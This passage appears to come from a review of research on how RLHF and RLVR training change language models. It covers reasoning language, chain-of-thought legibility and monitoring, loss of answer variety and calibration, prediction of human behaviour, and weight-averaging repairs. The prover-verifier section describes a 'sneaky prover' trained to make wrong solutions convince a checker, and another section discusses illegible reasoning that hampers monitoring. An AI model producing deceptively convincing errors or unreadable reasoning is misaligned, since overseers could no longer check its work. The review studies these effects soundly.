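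For R1 itself, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Over the whole stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. Rewards for correct answers continued throughout, which may have protected the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also had the helpfulness reward model judge only the summary that follows the reasoning, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Rewards for correct answers therefore remained the main influence on how the model reasons.

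### Making a model reason in a chosen language

Several groups have tried to make existing models from DeepSeek and others reason in a chosen language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on maths and science questions in 11 languages. Instructions alone often failed. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 almost always thought in English when told to think in French. So they started the model's reasoning for it, with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would think in that language. On AIME problems, this raised the share of reasoning in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9%.

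The table shows the accuracy of four of the models before and after this change, averaged over all the languages. MGSM contains grade-school maths problems.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork, 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

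The losses are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. The AIME results give limited support to Qi and colleagues' claim that the drop shrinks as models get larger. The 14-billion-parameter model lost more points than the 7-billion one, and the larger Skywork model lost 15.2 points against 14.0 for a smaller version. The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 100 or 250 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in the chosen language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

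These models reasoned best in English, even when the question was in another language. They probably did worse in other languages because they had less practice in them. Human readability in general can't explain the gap, since many people can read English. But someone who reads only Thai can follow the reasoning only if the model works in Thai, where it reasons less well.

Other studies fit this explanation. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Tam and colleagues found that making models reason in the language of the question lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but helped on questions about a particular culture. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), researchers trained versions of a model to think in English, in Korean, or in English with the key Korean terms left untranslated. Thinking only in Korean clearly lowered reasoning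 accuracy. Thinking only in English caused other errors because the model mistranslated the question and gradually lost track of the original wording. The mixture did best in most cases.

A restriction can even help if it moves the model towards a language it handles well. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in the Latin or the Chinese script notably improved accuracy compared with leaving the script unrestricted.

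### Forbidding a model to mix languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested language mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Given 500 competition maths problems in Chinese, the model switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers. Many of the switches resembled those of bilingual people. For instance, the model might use "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the English word is less ambiguous and takes one token instead of two.

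Li and colleagues then blocked every English word while the model was writing but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 points. On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers suggest that it had learned this kind of problem better in Chinese but switched to English by default.

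They also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using this network to decide which switches to allow raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the exam problems. The gains varied between repeats, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. If they replicate, neither allowing every switch nor banning them all is the best policy.

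The blocking experiment may exaggerate the value of mixing languages. Suddenly banning the word the model would have written next can disrupt a sentence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of constraint may itself do harm. A model trained to stay in Chinese would have had time to adapt. The model in DeepSeek's experiment had that time, and its maths scores hardly changed.

Li and colleagues trace language mixing to RLVR, though they call this conclusion preliminary. In the Qwen family, the base model switched languages in 14.8% of its answers to the Chinese problems. The rate was 8.8% for the assistant trained with SFT and RLHF, and 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. People generally write and prefer answers in one language, so SFT and RLHF would discourage switching, while RLVR would allow it. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. In the same tests, R1-Zero switched languages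 in 10.9% of answers and R1 in 27.1%, even though only R1 had been rewarded for language consistency. Li and colleagues suspect that always choosing the most likely next token affected this result.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

A bilingual reader could follow most of this mixed text, but some models' reasoning is much stranger. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage that the evaluation group METR found in the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed shortly by a note that the final code comes next.

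Illegible text may still help a model reason. In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), Jose found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's account, removing those passages considerably reduced performance. This suggests that the models were using them, but it doesn't show that the illegibility itself helped. Removing readable passages of the same length might have reduced performance as much, and a clear version of the same steps might have worked just as well. To find out whether readability reduces performance, researchers would need to replace the illegible passages with plain versions and see whether the answers got worse.

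### Training for solutions that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring this loss in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. At OpenAI, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions no longer looked like human ones and people with limited time found them hard to judge.

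One experiment set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles. It earned a reward as a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did the same. Seeing many convincing fakes makes the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a fake can't easily match.

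Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at catching the sneaky one's errors. No human had rewarded the prover for readability, so the effects of training against a small model carried over to people. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on an imitation of human approval made wrong answers harder to spot.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and 20 points is a large loss on simple arithmetic problems.

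Kim and Lee suspected that the tax arose because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They trained one model, the solver, purely for correctness, and another, the translator, to keep the solver's answers but rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
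|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, rewarded for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

Separating the jobs removed almost all of the loss. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Kim and Lee's own version of the single-model game did far worse than Kirchner and colleagues' and may have been a weak baseline. Kim and Lee note that the model in their version had no room to reason before it wrote its explanation, which could explain much of the loss. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to follow.

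If the result holds, an explanation can be made readable without reducing accuracy, but this takes extra computing, the unit Leike proposed for the alignment tax. The translator does not make the solver's own reasoning readable, however. A person who reads the translation can check whether the answer follows but can't be sure how the solver reached it. That is enough for a maths problem, but not for safety researchers, who read chains of thought mainly to check a model's reasoning for anything harmful.

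### A theorem about language drift

Sullivan and Koller argue that readability and performance conflict as a matter of mathematics. They define a model's language drift as its distance from the way people write:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\mathrm{human}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the answer. $P_{\mathrm{human}}$ gives the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human language. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do and grows as the model makes human responses less likely.

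They prove that training for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. SFT does set a limit, because the model has to stay reasonably close to a fixed set of examples. Their third theorem concerns cost. For any cap $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser cap $\delta$ that permits a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

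The proof is short. The policy with the highest possible reward, $\pi^*$, always gives the likeliest correct answer and gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, so $\pi^*$ has infinite drift. Now take $\pi_\epsilon$, the best policy under the cap, and mix in a little of $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_\lambda=\lambda\,\pi^*+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_\epsilon$$

The mixture scores higher than $\pi_\epsilon$, the best policy under the cap, so its drift must exceed the cap. That drift is still finite, so it serves as the looser cap $\delta$. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks.

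The theorem holds, but it supports that conclusion much less than it seems to. The infinite drift of $\pi^*$ comes from its answers, and its reasoning plays no part in the proof. A model can therefore exceed the cap even if every sentence it writes is ordinary.

Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly. Imagine a model that reproduces the reasoning of people who got it right with probability $p$, and otherwise the reasoning of people who got it wrong. Everything it writes is something a person would have written. Its drift is

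$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{p}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

which is the smallest drift that any model with accuracy $p$ can have on this question.

| Accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The cap always lowers reward, as the theorem requires, but a cap of 2.09 lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They also acknowledge that they have not established how steeply reward falls as the cap tightens, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to insist on readable reasoning.

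They defend the theorem with a problem that most people get wrong. If a model kept the usual human reasoning but gave the right answer, they argue, the reasoning would no longer lead to the answer, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead reason like the few people who succeed. Suppose one person in a thousand solves the problem. A model that solves it 99% of the time, always in those people's words, has a drift of about 4.6. A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time and copies ordinary people the rest of the time has about the same drift. The measure doesn't distinguish a rare but clear proof from nonsense, because both models rarely give the usual human response.

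### Drift on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In their experiments on how drift arises, Sullivan and Koller expected it mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where reinforcement learning has to discover new behaviour. If the model can already do a task, training only needs to bring that ability out, so the language is less likely to change.

They trained three small base models on grade-school maths, using either SFT on written solutions or RLVR, with five random seeds for each. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points and asked other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. The table compares the best checkpoint from each run, and a negative figure means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder for the guessers to follow than the SFT model's.

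| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About 61% of its responses gave the right answer either first or last, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as readable under RLVR as under SFT. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first, and RLVR made their reasoning harder to follow. These differences remained between checkpoints with similar accuracy, so the weaker models' mistakes don't fully explain them.

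This fits the hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems can't rule out other differences between Qwen and the rest. The drift was also mild. When asked the price of grooming a dog after a 30% discount, an RLVR-trained Llama model wrote that the dog itself cost $100, then gave the correct price for the grooming. Its reasoning was muddled, but a person could follow it.

Models trained with different seeds also had trouble interpreting each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR models were worse than SFT models at guessing one another's answers. Each training run seems to have produced its own reasoning habits, which could make it harder to use one model to monitor another.

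Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of these experiments tests whether a cap on drift lowers reward. That would require training the same model on the same hard task under several caps. Their accuracy figures show no sign of the trade-off, though they come from small models and easy problems. Llama and Gemma became more accurate and more readable after SFT, and Qwen became more accurate under RLVR without becoming less readable. However, SFT needs written solutions, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved.

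## Effects on variety, calibration and the prediction of human behaviour

Most benchmarks take one answer to each question and check whether it is right, so a model that always tells the same joke about coffee can score as well as one that can tell fifty. Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, or whether its probabilities match how often people would make each choice. Variety, calibration and the prediction of human behaviour all depend on how a model spreads probability over its possible answers, which RLHF changes.

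### Less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Their RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only with SFT, but gave less varied answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, likewise describes RLHF models as generalising well to new prompts while favouring the most likely answers. Researchers call severe narrowing of this kind mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most probable outcome. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes mode collapse to training objectives that overemphasise a narrow set of preferred answers.

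However, further training does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can leave answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks where a predictable model does badly. It compares the 8 and 70 billion parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four assistants built on each: Meta's own, and the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the full training recipe.

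They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base models chose the numbers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The assistants chose 7 far more often, and Meta's chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The SFT models' answers were the closest to even.

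When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the assistants spread their choices more evenly, but they did it by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this kind usually contains about three repeats, as the base models' sequences did. The assistants' sequences most often had no repeats, which would happen by chance in about one in 650 sequences.

Each model played rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek to test whether predictability put it at a disadvantage. Its opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

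| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

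The base models did best in every column, though they fell well short of random play. Preference training accounts for only part of the drop from the base models' scores. In rock paper scissors, DPO lowered the score about twice as much as SFT had. In hide and seek, SFT lowered it more than DPO did, with the smaller model losing 52 points after SFT and another 32 after DPO.

An assistant that can run a program can use one to generate random numbers, so these losses are easy to work around, but creative writing has no such substitute. West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on four everyday topics, and people compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. On every topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original and an assistant wrote the one judged most pleasant. Preference rankings had a correlation of 0.34 with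 pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so such judgements would give a reward model little basis for favouring original poems. The study was small, with five poems from each model on each topic. Readers also liked the base model's poems least overall, despite their originality.

### Why preference for the familiar narrows a model

The exact solution to the RLHF objective makes high-scoring answers more likely, which explains why a model drops its worse jokes. But answers with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities they had before RLHF, so the solution does not explain why a model would also drop jokes that are just as good as the one it keeps.

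Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters break these ties by choosing the more familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and tend to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. The researchers call the resulting preference typicality bias, and use the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is. They then split the reward into two parts:

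$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The first part is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for familiarity, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, so the two factors combine:

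$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any familiarity bonus makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the model's distribution. Among answers of equal quality, this works like lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. The table shows this effect for five equally good jokes.

| Before training | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=5$ | $\gamma=10$ |
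|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 64% | 85% |
| 25% | 28% | 26% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 1% |
| 15% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |

A joke that was only slightly more likely than the others at first ends up as almost the only one the model tells. This can happen even if the raters don't find it funnier and the reward model reproduces their preferences accurately.

The researchers measured the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using the probabilities of one base model and 0.65 using another's. When the difference in typicality between an answer and its rival rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some of this preference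 may be legitimate, because the pairs were matched only on correctness, and text to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised.

The measured values can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, though, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the average is the total divided by 200, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 becomes about 0.003 and, with $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is only about 1.03. For a 20-token joke, $\gamma$ would be about 1.3. On this rough calculation, the bias pushes in the predicted direction but is too weak to explain a near-total collapse by itself. SFT, which had already removed much of the Tülu models' unpredictability, must be part of the explanation.

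### Getting variety back with a different prompt

The proposed remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set, whereas a request for one joke most typically gets a stock joke.

The researchers scored variety by how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, with 100 as the maximum. These are averages over several commercial and open models:

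| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for several answers together. Asking for a plain list gives about two-thirds of it for poems and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

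In a test of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with ordinary prompts, the variety score fell from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Prompting with Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 15, which the researchers report as 66.8% of the base model's variety. The size of the original loss is less certain, because Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, quotes a fall from 20.8 to 10.8 for the same work, probably from a different version of the paper.

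A lack of variety can also lower accuracy when one model writes training material for another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition maths problems with each kind of prompt, had another model solve them, and trained a small Qwen base model on the results. Its average score on three maths tests was 40.7% before this training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the score to 34.5%, while problems requested as a list raised it to 42.1% and those from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 45.5%.

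### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

Sharpening also harms calibration. With $\gamma=2$, a 70–30 split between two answers becomes 84–16, though the model is right no more often than before. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened after post-training.

Many developers estimate a model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. They sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups:

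$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers split evenly between two groups give an entropy of 0.69, which suggests doubt, while ten answers in one group give zero, which suggests certainty. The method fails if training has taught the model to repeat one answer whether or not it knows the truth.

Liu measured how often this happens, using ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. When answers that shared many pairs of words were grouped together, all ten of an aligned model's answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions. Grouping by a numerical measure of meaning instead raised that share to 79%.

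On the affected questions, the entropy is zero for both right and wrong answers, so it distinguishes them no better than chance. Liu expresses this as a score of 0.5, the probability that the method rates a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one, counting ties as half. Entropy calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer did somewhat better, at 0.603, and reached 0.724 on grade-school maths. Keeping only the half of the maths answers that looked most certain raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, so the model's token probabilities still contained useful information about its errors there. Over all the TruthfulQA questions, however, the same measure was barely better than chance.

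The loss of variety differs greatly between models. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the share of questions where all the answers fell into one group rose from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% after it. For a model based on Mistral 7B, the share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the cause, but the stage-by-stage evidence for this is a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much each stage of training contributed to the much larger rise in the Qwen model. A Tülu 3 model that had been through both DPO and RLVR reached only 0.5%, so preference training doesn't have to cause much loss of variety.

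If post-training had only sharpened the model's distribution, raising the temperature should undo much of the change. Liu found that a temperature of 1.5 lowered the 40% figure only to 38%. This suggests that post-training changed more than the sharpness, although the test is inexact because temperature acts on one token at a time, while the exponent $\gamma$ acts on whole answers.

### Predicting what people do

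A model trained on human writing should be able to predict human choices, including mistakes. Psychologists and economists already use language models in place of research participants. They usually use assistant models, because those are the easiest to use.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They asked researchers to contribute data from behavioural experiments and compiled it into Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it didn't.

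For each response, the model reads the transcript up to that point and assigns a probability $p$ to what the person did next. Its score is the average of $-\log p$, the same loss as in supervised learning, so lower is better. A response the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. A model therefore scores badly if it is confident that people will choose correctly and they don't.

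Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on transcripts set aside for testing. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every comparison. They divided the difference in each experiment by the spread of the scores within it (a measure called Cohen's $d$). The base model's average advantage was 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models trained to process images.

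These effects are small; by the usual convention, even 0.2 counts as small. If the scores followed bell curves, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model beat one from the assistant about 53% of the time. The consistency of the effects across model families and sizes is more impressive than their average magnitude.

The gap has also grown for instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This means post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people. It doesn't prove that new assistants predict people worse than old ones did, because the base models became better at it over the same generations.

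Post-training also changes which choice a model ranks as most likely, and overconfidence alone can't explain this. People are inconsistent, so a model that puts too much probability on its top choice is penalised for every unexpected response, even if it ranks the most common one first. Binz and colleagues removed this penalty by ignoring the probabilities and counting how often each model's top choice matched the person's. Sharpening alone leaves the top choice unchanged, so it would have given base and post-trained models the same score, but the post-trained models matched people less often.

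The result did not depend on how the researchers presented the transcripts. They used plain text for all the models because it gave the best scores. The assistants did even worse with their usual chat format. Telling a model the participant's age, gender, nationality and other details hardly helped, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the rules of thumb people rely on from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would explain why reasoning models, whose training mostly rewards correctness, lost slightly more than instruction-tuned ones. It also means human preferences can't be the only cause of the losses.

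### When post-trained models predict people better

Post-training makes predictions worse in some situations but not all. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good recommends it to a buyer, who must decide over 20 rounds how far to trust the seller. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and people's decisions.

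| Setting | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The switch even happens within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models predicted people's choices better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models did better in 82 comparisons and aligned models in 4. By then people were responding to how the other player had treated them, and some retaliated or bluffed. In one-round games people stay closer to the textbook solution, as did the aligned models' predictions.

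The researchers conclude that post-training shifts a model from predicting what people do to predicting what people would approve of. They argue that general forgetting can't explain the results, because a model that had merely got worse would not beat its base model at predicting what people do in lotteries. The aligned models also weren't just describing how they themselves would play. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do in two of the games, the base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons.

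Binz and colleagues found some loss in every kind of experiment, including risky choices, which seems to conflict with the lottery result. Different scoring methods may explain part of the conflict. Correlation can stay high even when all of a model's probabilities are too extreme, as long as they rise and fall with people's choices, whereas Binz and colleagues' measure heavily penalises overconfidence. For lotteries, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart also compared the models with the average choice of about 30 people, which is easier to predict than one person's next response.

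### Human approval and human style

Most of the evidence here suggests that RLHF makes models less like people. Those who worry that it makes models less capable by making them conform to human style assume the opposite. Binz and colleagues cite *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025), which compared grammar and rhetoric and found that instruction-tuned models write less like people than their base models do. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that raters tend to prefer the less human-like of two answers.

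*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on social media. Nine open models wrote replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell these from replies by people. In the initial test, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Replies from the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. Toxicity was one of the most reliable clues, along with emotional tone, but few developers would want their assistant to match human toxicity.

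Pagan and colleagues also report that when they generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that looked most human to a classifier, it was further in meaning from what the real person had written. This trade-off may not support the style claim, because picking the best of 20 by one standard usually means getting a worse result by another. They also measured meaning by similarity to one person's reply, which doesn't show whether the model's reply was true or sensible.

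Post-training strengthens some human habits. People favour 7 when asked for a random number, avoid repeats when they try to look random, and become more confident after winning a round. West and Potts found all three habits in the assistants and much weaker forms of them in the base models. In these cases, a model became worse at a task by becoming more like a person. This is the closest the evidence comes to the original claim, but the tasks are narrow, and the researchers did not test whether raters' preferences had caused the habits.

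Training a model to behave like people can also make it better at predicting them. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments. On tasks that were not in its training data, it predicted people better than its base model did, with an average effect of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is about twice the size of the average loss from instruction tuning or reasoning training. Whether post-training damages this ability therefore depends on what the training rewards. The experiment did not check whether Centaur had become worse at anything else.

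RLHF can make a language model less capable in some respects, because training it towards answers people approve of tends to narrow what it produces. The model may then give less varied answers, signal its errors less reliably, and predict people less accurately when they don't behave as they should. Training for correct answers can do some of the same damage, and how much depends on the training method. These losses matter to a novelist who wants an unexpected line or a psychologist who wants a simulated participant. They can occur even while scores hold steady or rise in maths, programming and factual knowledge, where the user wants one right answer.

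## What attempts at repair show about whether ability is lost

When a model's score drops after RLHF, trying to restore it helps to show whether the ability is gone or only unused. The smaller the change that restores the score, the more of the ability must have survived. Recovery with a better prompt is the strongest evidence that the ability remains, because prompting changes none of the weights. A model that needs long retraining has probably lost more.

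Some repairs don't show whether RLHF erased an ability or only hid it. Mixing in weights from before RLHF can restore an ability even if training erased it, because the old weights still contain it. A training method that prevents the loss doesn't show what the usual method does to the ability either. But if the repaired model still scores as well on people's preferences, pleasing them did not require the loss.

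### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared many repairs on the same model in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. In each round of their main training method, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those. They measured losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their figures leave out any damage from instruction tuning.

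As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell, within a range of about 1.5 points. Translation scores fell much further, on a chart whose scale runs from 5 to 30 points. The reading scores are harder to interpret. They ranged from only about 11 to 18 out of 100, which suggests that many answers didn't match the short reference text, so some of the decline could come from wordier answers.

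The repair that worked best was also one of the simplest. It averages each weight in the model before RLHF with the same weight afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = w\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Lin and colleagues average a model's weights from before and after RLHF. They recommend a ratio of $w=0.2$, which reduced the losses in ability without lowering the reward. Their formula makes this the share of the new weights, but it is more likely the share of the old ones, because their charts show nearly the full reward at ratios from 0.2 to 0.4. On that reading, a weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it would become 0.58.

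Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising departures from the old model's predictions all reduced the losses of ability, but they also reduced the reward. At a given level of reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all of these methods. Averaging also helped more than a KL penalty.

Averaging even did better than replaying pretraining text, the idea behind PPO-ptx, on two of the three kinds of task. Replay did better only on reading comprehension, although the researchers used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suspect that the sample of pretraining text was too small to cover everything the model could do. It contained at most about 1.6 billion tokens, 0.13% of the original 1.2 trillion.

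### Why some layers should keep more of their old weights

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and OpenLLaMA-3B has 26. Lin and colleagues reasoned that the early layers detect basic features of words that are useful for almost any task, while later layers are more specialised. Two models trained for different purposes may have learned different but equally useful features, and averaging the models can combine both sets.

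They support this with a theorem about a much simpler classifier. Suppose each model uses $n$ features, $n_o$ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability $p$. Averaging then helps more on similar tasks than on unrelated ones, by

$$F\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F\!\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where $F$ is an increasing function. If the models share all their features, the two terms are equal and the extra benefit is zero. If they share none, the first term becomes $F((1-p)\sqrt{2n})$, as if one model had twice as many features. The more varied the features, the less likely they are to fail together.

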